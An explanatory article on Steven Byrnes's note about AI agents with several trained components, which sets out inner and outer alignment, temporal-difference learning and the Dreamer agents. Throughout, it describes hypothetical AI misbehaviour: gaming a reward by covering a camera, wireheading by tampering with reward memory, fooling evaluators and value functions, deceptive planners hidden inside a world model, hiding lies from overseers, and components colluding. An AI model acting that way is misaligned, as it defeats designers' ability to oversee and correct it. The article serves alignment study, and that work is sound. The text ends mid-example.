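# Steven Byrnes's "Note on algorithms with multiple trained components" (2022)

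## What does the note say, and what is an algorithm with multiple trained components?

"Note on algorithms with multiple trained components" is a short post that the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes published on the discussion forum LessWrong on 20 December 2022. It concerns machine-learning systems with several trained parts that do different jobs. For example, an agent might have one part that predicts what will happen next, another that estimates how well things are going, and a third that picks actions. Much writing on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, assumes a simpler system with one large network trained to reduce a single number.

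Byrnes has a physics PhD from Berkeley and works at the Astera Institute, according to Shapira in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. Byrnes researches the safety of AI that would learn roughly as the brain does, and says he is usually the only person on Earth explicitly discussing the safety of that particular design.

The note takes about two minutes to read and received four comments. This account relies on Byrnes's other posts and comments because the note's text was not available.

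### Loss, reward and the parts of an agent

A programmer who builds a machine-learning system writes a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an automatic procedure finds good settings for them. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), the paper behind the original sense of "inner alignment", starts from the fact that people specify an objective instead of programming each parameter by hand. Usually the objective is a loss function, a number that is high when the system does badly. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. Gradient descent, the standard procedure, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then nudges that parameter in the direction that lowers it.

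Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* divides modern AI into architectures, learning rules and training signals, and argues that AI researchers have largely mastered the first two but barely explored the third. An algorithm with multiple trained components is defined mostly by its training signals, since it uses different signals to train different parameters.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect more of a signal called reward. The designer writes a reward function, which scores what happens to the agent. Byrnes treats this function as an ordinary piece of source code that anyone can identify. His example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, whose chess version receives +1 for giving checkmate, −1 for being checkmated and 0 for a draw. Agents that play Atari games often receive the on-screen score as their reward.

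Reward provides much less guidance than a loss. For example, a reward of −1 at move 60 of a chess game does not show that the blunder was at move 23. Reinforcement learners therefore commonly train a value function, which estimates how much reward a situation or plan will lead to. The distinction between reward and value is important throughout Byrnes's writing on this subject. In chess, the reward function is computed from the board and gives no signal until the game ends, while the value function produces a forecast at every move. If the agent has a world model (a trained part that predicts what will happen next), the value function can also use that model's internal variables as inputs. It may then assign a high or low value to something as abstract as "my opponent is short of time".

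The remaining part is the policy, which proposes or chooses actions. Reinforcement learning researchers also call the policy the actor and the value function the critic. Wikipedia's *Actor-critic algorithm* defines this family of algorithms as combining an actor that determines which actions to take with a critic that evaluates them. Some agents also have a planner, which proposes sequences of actions for the value function to evaluate. The planner may be trained or written by a programmer.

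Byrnes combined these pieces in a 2021 post, *My AGI threat model*, where he suggests that people will build artificial general intelligence (AGI) through model-based reinforcement learning. According to a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, the designers in his scenario supply a reward function, and the agent learns a world model, a value function and a planner or actor. The agent keeps updating all three after deployment. Byrnes also expects researchers to spend most of their effort on learning these parts well and relatively little on choosing the reward function.

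An agent with this design evaluates plans using its learned value function, not the reward function, which can only score things once they happen. Byrnes stresses that the two functions can disagree even if the designer has written a perfect reward function. He uses "inner alignment" to mean that they agree.

### One loss or several

Two trained components are separate to the extent that different training signals adjust their parameters. A language model trained only to predict text is one component because a single loss adjusts every layer, even though the model may have billions of parameters in dozens of layers and circuits that do quite different jobs.

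In *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, Pfau and Vinyals (2016) compare two families of algorithms with this structure, actor-critic methods and generative adversarial networks. In a generative adversarial network, one network produces, say, fake photographs while a second learns to tell them from real ones. In both families, one model does something and another evaluates it. Pfau and Vinyals show that a generative adversarial network amounts to an actor-critic method in an environment where the actor cannot affect the reward.

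Pfau and Vinyals also explain why the number of losses matters for training. With one loss, a small enough step of gradient descent lowers that loss, and an engineer can watch it fall. When each model minimises what they call its own private loss, every step changes the other model's problem, and there may be no single quantity that falls during training. Ordinary gradient descent can then oscillate or collapse onto degenerate solutions. They nonetheless see great potential in such hybrids, and mention a hypothesis that the brain also runs on a combination of many local losses.

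Counting components is harder than this suggests, because parts that do different jobs often have separate training signals but don't have to. AlphaZero has a hand-written planner and uses the rules of the game as a hand-written world model. A single network supplies both the policy and the value estimate, and DeepMind trained it on the sum of a policy loss and a value loss, so it could be counted as one component or two. The later MuZero replaces the rules with a learned model, which is also trained on the errors in the policy and value predictions. MuZero has a world model, a value function and a policy if components are counted by job, but the three share much of their training signal.

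Even if the world model and the value function are each a trillion numbers that nobody can interpret, an engineer still knows that there are two of them, where each is stored, what role it plays and how training updates it. The boundary between them allows interventions that a single undivided network would not, such as freezing one part while retraining the other.

Ben Amitay, a mathematics and computer science graduate, disputed the labels in a discussion of the AI researcher Yann LeCun's proposed architecture, which also has several such modules. He thought it very likely that the actor and the critic would each contain specialised world models and planning abilities. This seems right, because a critic has to forecast reward, and forecasting often requires some model of what comes next, whatever the diagram shows. A label like "critic" describes how a part is updated and where its output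 goes, but it doesn't guarantee what the part has learned to compute. Even if Amitay is right, the engineer still knows which signal shaped which numbers.

### One learning step

Suppose a delivery robot's reward function gives one point for each checkpoint it passes. At a junction, the robot turns left, finds an open door and rolls past a checkpoint. We can call the junction *s*, the place where the robot ends up *s′*, and the reward *r*, which here is 1. All three trained components can learn from this one move.

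The world model learns from its prediction error. Suppose it gave the door a 20 per cent chance of being open, and the door was open. A common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened, here −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. Gradient descent adjusts the world model so that in similar circumstances it would assign perhaps 30 per cent, which lowers the loss to about 1.20. The checkpoint played no part in this update, so the robot could improve its model of the building even on a day when it earned no reward.

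The value function learns by a rule called temporal-difference learning:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the current estimate of how much reward will follow from the junction, and V(s′) is the same estimate for the new position. The arrow means "replace the left side with the right side". The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves with each update.

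The rule follows from the definition of "value". The value of a situation is the expected sum of future rewards, each discounted by how far off it is: the first reward, plus γ times the second, plus γ² times the third, and so on. Everything after the first term equals γ times the value of the next situation. So if the estimates were correct, V(s) would equal r + γV(s′) on average, and the bracket in the formula, the temporal-difference error, would average zero. When it doesn't, the rule moves V(s) part of the way towards r + γV(s′), which is the better estimate because it includes the reward actually received.

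For example, suppose V(s) is 5, V(s′) is 8, the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The better-informed figure is 1 + 0.9 × 8 = 8.2. The error is 8.2 − 5 = 3.2, so the new V(s) is 5 + 0.1 × 3.2 = 5.32.

Only 1 of that 8.2 came from the reward function. The other 7.2 came from the value function's own estimate for the next position. Using this estimate makes the method efficient, because the robot can learn about the junction before the end of the day, but it also spreads errors. If V(s′) is too high, the update adds part of the excess to V(s), and later updates pass some of it on to the values of states that lead to *s*.

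A large agent's value function is a neural network rather than a table with an entry for every situation. The loss is half the square of the temporal-difference error, and gradient descent treats the target r + γV(s′) as fixed while adjusting V(s). But the same network produces V(s′), so changing the parameters also shifts the target, even when this is the only component being trained.

The policy changes last. Suppose it had rated left and right equally, at 50 per cent each. Left turned out better than the value function had expected, by 3.2, so the policy should make left more likely. A standard update is

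θ ← θ + β δ ∇ log π(a|s)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, β is another learning rate, δ is the temporal-difference error, and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action *a* in situation *s*. The symbol ∇ log π(a|s) is the direction in which to move the parameters so as to make that action more probable. If the policy keeps one adjustable score for each turn and β is 0.1, the probability of turning left rises from 50 to about 58 per cent.

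The reward affects the policy only through δ, and most of δ is an estimate. If the true value of the new position were 2 instead of 8, a correct value function would give an error of 1 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −2.2, and the same update rule would make the robot *less* likely to turn left. The policy's update rule can't detect a wrong estimate. Later experience has to correct the value function, which then corrects the policy through δ.

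### The Dreamer agents

A robot with a good world model can practice without a real corridor. The world model generates an imagined next situation and reward, and the value function and policy learn from those. Danijar Hafner and colleagues built the Dreamer series of agents on this idea, and *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes the third version, DreamerV3.

DreamerV3 has a world model, a critic and an actor. The world model compresses each image or sensor reading into a compact internal state and predicts the next state from the current one and the chosen action. Its loss penalises errors in reconstructing the input, in predicting the reward and whether the episode will continue, and any mismatch between the predicted state and the one computed from the real input. The critic and the actor then train on imagined sequences about fifteen steps long. The critic's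 loss measures how badly it predicted the total reward along these sequences. The actor's loss favours actions that led to higher totals than the critic expected, with a small bonus for randomness so that it keeps exploring.

The actor's training signal does not alter the world model, because Hafner and colleagues block the gradients between the two. This prevents the world model from learning predictions that merely lower the actor's loss. Reward still shapes the world model, because reward is one of the things it has to predict. The actor also influences the world model by controlling where the agent goes, which determines what data the world model learns from.

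DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks, from Atari games to simulated robot control, using the same settings for all of them. It was also the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human demonstrations. Collecting diamonds takes a long chain of steps (wood, then tools, then iron, then deep digging) with little reward along the way.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap went further with Dreamer 4, in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025). This agent reached diamonds, which takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions in sequence, after learning only from recordings of human play, with no practice in the game itself. It succeeded in fewer than one run in a hundred. How separate the agent's parts are depends on the stage of training. First the world model learns from video. Then a policy learns to imitate the recorded players, and its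 loss also adjusts the large network it shares with the world model. In the last stage, reinforcement learning on imagined play changes only the small output modules for policy and value.

So separate training signals are established engineering. Dreamer differs from the agents Byrnes describes in a way that matters for his argument, because its critic is used only during training. When the finished agent acts, the actor picks a move based on the world model's current state, without a planner that uses the critic to compare alternatives. AlphaZero and MuZero are closer to his picture, since they search through possible moves and use value estimates to choose among them. A flaw in Dreamer's critic can do harm only through what the actor has already learned from it, whereas in an agent that plans, the same flaw directly affects the next decision, even in situations that training never covered.

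## What do inner and outer alignment mean when several parts are trained?

When a planning agent's critic overrates a harmful plan, Byrnes calls that a failure of inner alignment. The term had a narrower meaning in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced it along with "outer alignment" and considered a single training process that produces a single model.

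### The 2019 definitions

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimizer" if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through parameter settings. Hubinger and colleagues call it the base optimizer, and the loss or reward it optimizes the base objective. Sometimes gradient descent finds a model that is itself an optimizer, such as a network that has learned to plan. They call such a model a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", and its goal the mesa-objective.

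Outer alignment means that the base objective matches what the programmers intend, and inner alignment means that the mesa-objective matches the base objective. The programmers write the base objective, while the mesa-objective is whatever goal happened to score well in training.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent that earns 1 for reaching a door, in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in every training maze, so the score doesn't distinguish between them. In a new maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the agent may head for the red objects as skilfully as it used to head for doors. The programmers chose a good base objective, but the model learned a different one that matched it in training.

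The inner problem arises only if training produces a mesa-optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues thought might be preventable. They also warned that "mesa-optimizer" refers to the whole trained network, not a subsystem inside it. An agent like AlphaZero does not fit this definition neatly. It certainly searches, but a programmer wrote the search, and what the search favours depends on a separately trained network.

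### Three losses and no single objective

The delivery robot described earlier learns from three signals at once, so it has three candidates for the base objective.

A low prediction loss in the world model is no evidence of whether the designer has built a robot that delivers parcels or one that damages them, because both would benefit from a perfect world model. The value function's loss also measures prediction error, but for reward. A robot that sits in its charging bay all day, earning no reward and predicting none, has a temporal-difference error of zero, the best possible score, even though it delivers no parcels. The policy's training signal comes closest to specifying an aim, but it depends on the value function's estimates, and a bad enough estimate reverses the signal.

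An engineer could add the three losses together, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero's policy and value losses, and gradient descent would minimize a single total. The robot still wouldn't have a single aim, because the total also falls when the robot merely gets better at predicting which doors are open.

Arbital's *On heterogeneous objectives*, an entry on a site that explains alignment ideas, treats having different objectives for different parts as normal in practical AI. Its example is existing self-driving cars, which have no precise definition of driving well. Vision, control and route planning each optimize for something different, and "driving well" is only implicit in how they fit together.

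It is equally unclear which part could be misaligned. The world model makes predictions but does not rank them by preference. A hand-written planner does the searching, and the value function only ranks the plans. A mesa-objective in the 2019 sense requires one learned model that contains both the search and the preferences. Such a model could still arise if, for example, the policy learned to plan on its own, but the agent can pursue a bad goal without one.

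### Byrnes's definitions

Byrnes avoids the problem by defining alignment in terms of the reward function, where the designer does try to express an aim, instead of the losses. In his *The technical alignment problem* (2022, revised 2026), outer alignment means that the reward function gives higher rewards when the agent is doing what the designer intends and lower rewards when it isn't. Inner alignment means that the value function's estimate of a plan matches the reward the plan would actually bring. If both hold, the agent approves a plan only when it fits the designer's intention, which can be anything from sharing humanity's values to inventing a better solar cell.

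Byrnes had already compared two kinds of learned agent in *Mesa-Optimizers vs "Steered Optimizers"* (2020). Here he knows that he is stretching the terms "inner" and "outer", and he warns readers that they have two uses. Humans can illustrate both. Hubinger and colleagues treat evolution, only by analogy, as the base optimizer and the brain as the model it found, so a person who decides not to have children shows the gap between evolution's objective and the brain's. In Byrnes's version, the genome corresponds to the programmer's code. It supplies innate drives, such as an aversion to pain, which act as the reward function, and the person learns the value function within one lifetime.

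A person's value function can go wrong even when their drives work properly. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches someone in the stomach, and the victim mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa. The victim's drive against pain responds correctly to the punch, but the victim flinches at Jessa from then on because the value function has linked the pain to the wrong concept. Byrnes calls this a failure of credit assignment.

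### A cleaning robot

Suppose a designer wants clean floors and builds a robot that gets a reward of 1 at the end of a run if its camera detects no dust, and 0 otherwise. The robot finds that covering the lens with a cloth also gets a reward of 1. Its value function learns to rate this plan at 1, which is accurate, so inner alignment is perfect. Outer alignment has failed, because the reward function gives a 1 for something the designer doesn't want.

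Now suppose the designer had foreseen the trick and made a covered lens earn 0. The reward function then agrees with the designer, at least for these two plans. This robot has swept many times and never covered the camera. Sweeping misses a patch in one run out of five, so its value is 0.8, which the value function estimates correctly. For covering, the value function can only extrapolate from similar images. A covered lens gives a plain image without dust, much like the images that came just before past rewards, so the estimate is 0.9. The planner picks the plan with the higher estimate, and the robot covers its camera. This time the failure is one of inner alignment, because the value function estimated 0.9 for a plan that earns a reward of 0.

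The robot then learns from the mistake. The run is over, so no later reward enters the value update, and with a learning rate α of 0.5 the new estimate is

0.9 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.9) = 0.45

Sweeping now has the highest estimate, and the designer has lost one run. If the untried plan had been to hose down the floor of a server room, the same update would have corrected the estimate, but only after the damage was done. Underestimates can last longer. If mopping would earn 0.95 on average but the value function rates it at 0.3, a robot that always picks the plan with the highest estimate never mops, so it never gets the evidence that would correct the error.

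Byrnes expects the problem to grow as agents become more capable, because a more capable agent thinks of more plans that nobody has tried, and the value function has the least evidence about those plans. Past rewards don't determine how it will rate them, because many value functions fit the same history. For example, an agent that lost reward each time its designer caught it lying may have learned to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught.

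In April 2025 Byrnes noticed that other researchers already had names for these two failures, though he had used all four terms for years without connecting them. His outer misalignment is roughly "specification gaming", in which an agent exploits a loophole in its scoring. In the racing game Coast Runners, an AI-controlled boat spun in circles to collect points. His inner misalignment is roughly "goal misgeneralization", as in the maze with the blue doors. The match is loose because most people who discuss goal misgeneralization are thinking of a single policy that training adjusts directly, without a separate world model. Byrnes also repeats a complaint from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares that "misgeneralization" wrongly suggests a mistake by the AI's own standards.

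### Rewards for behaviour and rewards for thoughts

Byrnes considers his inner/outer split natural only when the reward depends on outward behaviour or the state of the world. He calls such rewards "behaviorist", and they include nearly every reward function in the research literature, from winning at chess to balancing a pole. If an agent trained with one ends up with the wrong goal, Byrnes thinks it either earned reward for doing the wrong thing, which is an outer failure, or earned reward for doing the right thing for the wrong reasons, which is an inner failure. A robot that sweeps because it values dust-free images rather than dust-free floors is an example of inner failure. No behaviorist reward can correct the robot while it sweeps, because both motives produce the same sweeping.

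The distinction between inner and outer alignment is less clear when the reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. Suppose the designer adds an interpretability tool that reads the network's internal workings and subtracts reward whenever the robot considers covering the lens. The reward function can now penalise a bad reason directly. If it doesn't, the designer could fairly blame the reward function as well as the value function.

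Byrnes's split between inner and outer alignment works best for designs with behaviorist rewards, which he believes always lead to badly misaligned AGI. He thinks non-behaviorist rewards are the only hope of avoiding this.

### Value should not equal reward

Byrnes originally described the inner alignment problem in *My AGI threat model* as the danger that the value function differs from the reward function. A commenter replied that it *should* differ, because value includes later rewards. If an agent earns reward for being high up, the top of a slide has high reward but low value, because the agent is about to slide to the bottom. On this view, the value function is aligned when it solves the problem defined by the reward function, that is, when it meets the condition behind the update rule given earlier.

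Byrnes conceded the point and said he would compare the value function with the expected sum of rewards instead. His current definition, which refers to a plan's eventual reward, includes the correction.

But the corrected definition still has to specify whether it means what happens next in the agent's world model or in the actual world, the two options the commenter mentioned. Suppose the cleaning robot's world model predicts that a new spray will leave the floor spotless, but the spray actually leaves a sticky film that collects dust. The value function correctly rates spotless floors at 1, and the robot sprays and earns 0. The value function was perfectly aligned if judged against the world model, but inner alignment failed if the standard is the actual world, which is the natural reading of "eventual reward". An engineer who responded to that failure by retraining the value function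 would be repairing the wrong part. With several trained components, it seems better to record the world model's error separately.

The commenter later added that the value function must (almost) never be catastrophically wrong, and that good estimates on average are not enough. This also seems right, because a value function could be accurate on 9,999 plans out of 10,000 and the planner would still choose the remaining plan if the value function rated it highly enough.

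### When better prediction makes the agent worse

Byrnes describes a case that is awkward for his own definition. Suppose the cleaning robot could hack the memory that stores its reward and set the value to 1,000, which researchers call wireheading. If its value function predicted eventual reward perfectly, it would rate this plan at 1,000, and the robot would stop cleaning. A value function that rated the plan at 0 would keep the robot cleaning, but it would be misaligned by Byrnes's definition because its prediction of the reward would be wrong.

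Now suppose the robot learns more about its own hardware and the estimate rises from 0 to 500. The robot now prefers tampering to cleaning. Byrnes accepts that this update increases inner alignment, since it improves the prediction, but he says he still doesn't want it.

Designing the reward function to punish tampering doesn't solve the problem, as the alignment researcher Alex Turner explains in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). Any reward function has to run on a physical machine, and an agent with enough control over the world can change the machine's output. If the agent loses 100 when it tampers but gets 1,000 at every later step, it still gains by tampering. The argument applies to an agent that maximises the total output over a long period, and a perfectly accurate value function would lead a planner to do the same.

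Byrnes judges each update by whether it brings the value function closer to the designer's intention. The designer wants accurate estimates for sweeping and mopping, and a low estimate for tampering, however much reward it would bring. This seems the right standard, but it means that inner alignment is not always worth increasing. Byrnes still thinks the split between outer and inner alignment is an excellent starting point, but he doesn't expect the two halves to have unrelated solutions. Interpretability, for example, might let a designer compare the agent's goals with the intended ones without going through the reward function.

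### Turner's objection

Turner mainly criticizes a three-step strategy: write an objective that captures what people want, train the AI on it, and make the AI care only about that objective. He argues that each step adds a serious difficulty or an unnecessary assumption.

Suppose the goal is to make diamonds, and the objective scores each plan by how many diamonds an expert thinks it will produce. An AI that cares only about the score has a reason to look for plans that fool the expert. An AI that cares about diamonds has no such reason, because fooling the expert doesn't make more diamonds. Turner is 95 per cent confident that any such objective will give some inputs high scores for irrelevant reasons. If the AI cares only about the score, the designers have to stop it from exploiting those inputs by making the scoring more robust.

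He also argues that a loss or reward doesn't have to describe the final goal, and compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it a treat for lifting its front paws, because that moves the dog towards standing. The delivery robot's policy update fits this description, since the policy need not represent reward.

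Turner's remaining argument is based on human behavior. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that earlier rewards helped to form, not seeking whatever triggers his brain's reward circuitry. Turner concludes that human values are inner alignment failures, and that insisting on perfect inner alignment rules out the only process known to have produced such values.

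Hubinger has moved part of the way towards this view. Turner quotes him as saying that the biggest mistake in the original terminology was to presume that the right method is to find an aligned loss and then a model that optimizes for it. One reviewer of Turner's essay accepted the chisel comparison but concluded, unlike Turner, that it makes alignment harder, because designers have less control over what they get if reward only shapes an agent indirectly. Turner doesn't claim to have a method for controlling the result. He wrote that he would become more pessimistic if his approach yielded no experimentally confirmed insights within about a year. He also grants that it is fine to just reward wins in chess, where the rules define winning exactly.

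The split between inner and outer alignment is still useful for sorting failures, because a designer benefits from knowing whether the fault lies in what the reward function rewarded or in what the value function learned. It doesn't work as a plan to perfect both halves, and Byrnes rejects that plan too. He endorses Turner's title, though he doesn't remember whether he agreed with everything in the text.

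Byrnes and Turner may disagree more about the agent's design. Turner advises against building an actor that tries to maximise a grader's score, and an agent whose planner proposes plans for a value function to rate looks a lot like that. But Turner notes that people also rate their plans by how good the plans feel, without making that feeling the purpose. The danger probably depends on how hard the planner searches. A planner that searches through millions of plans for the highest rating is very likely to find one that the value function badly overrates, which is unlikely if it considers only three and takes the best.

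## Can the parts work against each other, or take over each other's jobs?

### Plans that the value function overrates

An agent that picks the highest-rated of many plans tends to pick one that its value function has overrated, even if the ratings are right on average. This is called the optimizer's curse.

Suppose every plan available to a robot is worth exactly 0, and the value function rates each one with an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). The highest rating averages about 1.5 among 10 plans and about 3.2 among 1,000, entirely because of error. It rises with the number of plans because a longer list is more likely to include a rare, large error. About one error in 10 exceeds 1.3, and about one in 1,000 exceeds 3.1.

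Errors of this kind grow slowly as the agent searches more plans (the best-rated of a million scores about 4.9). More search can still improve the agent's choices, even as it makes the agent more overoptimistic. If the plans' true values also vary, with a standard deviation of 1, then a plan's true value is on average half its rating. The best-rated of 1,000 plans is rated about 4.6 and worth about 2.3, while the best-rated of 10 is worth about 1.1.

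Rare, large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is a disaster that the value function rates above every ordinary plan. A planner that compares 10 plans has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding and choosing one of these disasters. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 10 per cent, and with 100,000 it is almost certain to choose one.

Byrnes expects capable agents to run into errors like this. His *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) examines LeCun's design, in which a hard-wired "intrinsic cost" module works like a reward function with the sign reversed and a trainable critic predicts future cost. LeCun only briefly suggests how the module could make the AI kind, so Byrnes works out one possible version. In this version, people score video frames for things like whether nearby humans are happy or in pain,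 a network learns to imitate the scores, and the designers freeze that network inside the module.

The AI could then fool either the frozen network or the critic. It might discover that the frozen network gives extreme scores to films with certain odd textures, then make such films and watch them on a loop. It could also fool the critic, especially when considering plans for new technology unlike anything the critic was trained on. Byrnes thinks the AI would probably end up with strange, unpredictable motivations, because nobody knew how to make neural networks reliable on inputs chosen to fool them.

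According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), a main system is more likely to exploit a helper system that directly supplies its training signal. Exploitation is less likely if the main system's goal has little to do with the helper's output, as when the helper is an interpretability tool that checks for mesa-optimizers. By this standard, a value function is at high risk of being exploited, because the policy learns from its output and the planner uses that output to rank plans.

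### Would an agent look for such errors?

Turner and Garrett Baker argue in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* (2022) that designers should avoid the problem instead of trying to build a flawless value function. They draw on Turner's diamond example to argue that an AI has a reason to fool its evaluator only if it cares about the score itself. They doubt that discounting suspiciously high scores would solve the problem, because a wide search would also find plans that are discounted too little.

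In an online discussion of this issue, one participant argued that the adversary is the agent's own planner, which searches for whatever the value function scores highest. Another replied that the planner is a tool the whole agent uses to get what it wants, not an independent agent. On this view, an agent that has learned to value diamonds would use its planner to work out how to get diamonds, not how to maximise its value function's output. It would have no particular reason to think of a fake diamond that its value function would score as a real one.

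The first participant thought that an intelligent agent would come up with the fake anyway. For example, a person who values saving lives may decide to freeze people's heads so that a computer can simulate them later, although nothing in that person's past involved anything like it.

The two agreed that an agent is optimizing for its value function if it searches through possible futures with its world model and takes the action with the highest value estimate. They still disagreed about agents without a planner. Suppose the critic overrates blue diamonds. One participant expected the actor to absorb this error during training and, on finding a bucket of blue paint, to start painting diamonds. The other expected it to pursue only the kinds of things that had led to good feedback, which never included painted diamonds.

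Byrnes told Turner that Turner's objection was really to simple graders that never update and have to evaluate an enormous range of plans. He said that, from the AI's point of view, the fake is a brilliant way to make lots of diamonds. The AI still conflicts with its programmer even if its parts don't conflict with each other. Turner then clarified that he meant only agents that mainly or solely optimize the grader's output.

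People are a useful test case because they don't compare millions of plans. Turner says he usually considers three at most. In the comments on *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a critic pointed out that people still fall into cults and crazy ideologies, and that an AI as capable as a whole society might need to search as much as a society does. Turner accepted this as evidence that dangerous thoughts are more common than he had assumed, but noted that in most such cases other people had designed the ideas to win converts.

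The reply that the planner serves the whole agent seems right for errors that the agent can recognise. An agent that values diamonds has a reason to drop a plan if it knows the plan would merely fool it. But if its value function counts a fake as a diamond, no part of the agent will reject a plan to get the fake. Whether the agent makes this error then depends on whether its search finds such a plan, which is more likely when the search is wider.

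### Parts that fail at their own task

Amitay raised two less dramatic possibilities when he discussed LeCun's design with Byrnes. The critic might never learn to estimate value well, or the actor might come to maximise something other than the critic's output. He considers neither exotic, because each part's task is defined in terms of the other.

The value of a situation depends on what the policy will do next. Suppose the delivery robot earns 10 if it turns left after a certain door and loses 10 if it turns right. At first the policy chooses each turn half the time, so going through the door is worth 0. Once the policy has learned to turn left nine times out of ten, going through the door is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If the value function still gives 0, its estimate is now too low by 8. If another route is worth 3, the planner will avoid the door, and the error will persist, as it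 did with mopping.

The consequences of a bad policy depend on the agent's design. Suppose the robot trained in a building where open doors always led to checkpoints, and its policy learned to head for open doors. In a new building, one open door leads to a busy street. An agent like DreamerV3 doesn't use its critic when it acts, so the robot would drive into the street even if its critic rated the street correctly. An agent with a planner can reject the action its policy proposes if it also considers a better plan.

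Byrnes's definitions of outer and inner alignment don't cover this failure, because the policy could steer the robot into traffic even if the reward function and the value function were both perfect.

### A planner hidden inside another part

A commenter made a similar objection to Byrnes's definitions but had a more alarming failure in mind. In Byrnes's picture of a brain-like agent, a "thought generator" proposes thoughts and plans, and the value function rates them. The commenter suggested that a smart planner with its own aims could arise inside the thought generator. This planner could work out its situation and propose plans that served its aims but that the value function would rate highly. The commenter thought this might be quite likely, because the thought generator supplies most of the agent's ability and nobody understands how it works.

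Byrnes thinks a hidden planner is unlikely to develop inside the world model. He expects programmers to design the world model specifically for modelling the world, so training would search effectively among world models but not among arbitrary programs, some of which are self-contained planners. A hidden planner would also need its own versions of machinery the programmers have already built into the agent, such as temporal-difference learning and a way to simulate the results of a plan. Byrnes considers a search over arbitrary programs an extremely inefficient way to build all that.

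Byrnes gives further reasons in *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning* (2021), which concerns world models trained only on prediction error. Such a model usually learns by predicting data that already exist, such as the next word of an old text. Since the answer is fixed, the model can't improve its score by changing the world to match its prediction.

Training by gradient descent also helps. Some patterns of memory access can flip bits in neighbouring memory, so a network's activity could in principle change the stored answer to match its guess. Training by trial and error would reinforce this trick because it lowers the loss. Gradient descent, as engineers normally compute it, accounts only for the effects of the program's intended operations, so it does not systematically favour the trick.

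Byrnes also notes that a model can lose this protection if people secretly watch its predictions and buy any stock it expects to rise. Their buying pushes the price up, which confirms the prediction, and the model drifts towards self-fulfilling prophecies. To prevent this, he suggests giving the model information about how others use its predictions. The agents he has in mind normally meet this condition already, because an agent's world model has access to its plans and actions.

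Byrnes's confidence depends on the design. He mainly has in mind a world model that resembles a graph of linked concepts, and he admits it is hard to know what layer 100 of a 200-layer network is calculating. In the comments on *Thoughts on safety in predictive learning*, he finds the argument for deceptive planners very plausible for robots trained by reinforcement learning, whose work requires foresight, but he doesn't think it applies to a pure predictor. So it matters whether the world model learns only from prediction, as DreamerV3's very nearly does, or shares a network with the policy, as Dreamer 4's does.

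The commenter later described a version that requires no deception. In this scenario, the world model gets good at predicting whether a plan will serve the agent's goals. The value function learns to rely on these predictions because they forecast reward better than its own crude estimates do. Eventually it mostly passes them on, and the agent pursues goals that exist as beliefs in its world model. In unfamiliar situations, those goals could differ from anything that reward had confirmed.

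Byrnes answered that the value function is more like a big table that adds up the good and bad associations of all the concepts in a thought. The thought of getting up to fetch candy gains value from "eating candy" and loses value from "standing up" if the person is tired. Thoughts about one's own goals get their values in the same way, from past rewards. He suspected that the commenter was treating the parts as intelligent agents rather than as components of a larger machine.

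But a table doesn't rule out the commenter's story. The table could give a very large weight to a single concept, such as "this will achieve my goals", and the world model would then determine which plans the concept applies to. This seems more likely than a deceptive planner, since ordinary temporal-difference learning could produce it.

### Do separate data structures help?

Amitay first asked what difference LeCun's design makes to alignment, since he saw the same problems in it as elsewhere. Byrnes replied that the design changes which research is useful. He finds most work on aligning language models irrelevant to his own, because he can assume that the world model and the value function are separate data structures with known roles. Amitay distrusted these labels and preferred to look at the architecture and training methods. He also warned that planning and values can end up in the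 world model unless designers actively prevent it.

Byrnes said that he could call the reward function "function #5829" and the value function "function #6241" and still explain, step by step, why the agent would try to kill us. He worries most about a failure in which the world model predicts, the planner plans and the critic evaluates, each doing only its intended job, and together they produce a plan to kill people. Amitay agreed that rewards that don't match human values are probably the first problem to address, and that some stories about hidden planners are unlikely.

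Renaming the functions shows that Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on the names, but it doesn't answer the point about values leaking into the world model. If some do, an engineer who freezes the value function to preserve the agent's aims may fail, because the world model is still changing. Measurements from trained agents could show how much leaks, but neither of them offered any.

Checking each component separately may not be enough either. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues that deception in a network lies in how its components interact, so they must be individually harmless and also unable to combine to produce deception.

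### Two older essays

The Arbital essay "On heterogeneous objectives" discusses this worry about collusion. Suppose two agents each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft earns the thief 1, but if the other agent interferes, that agent earns 1 and the thief loses 2. Both agents can earn 1 every day if each lets the other steal in return for the same favour, even though the risk of interference seems enough to deter them.

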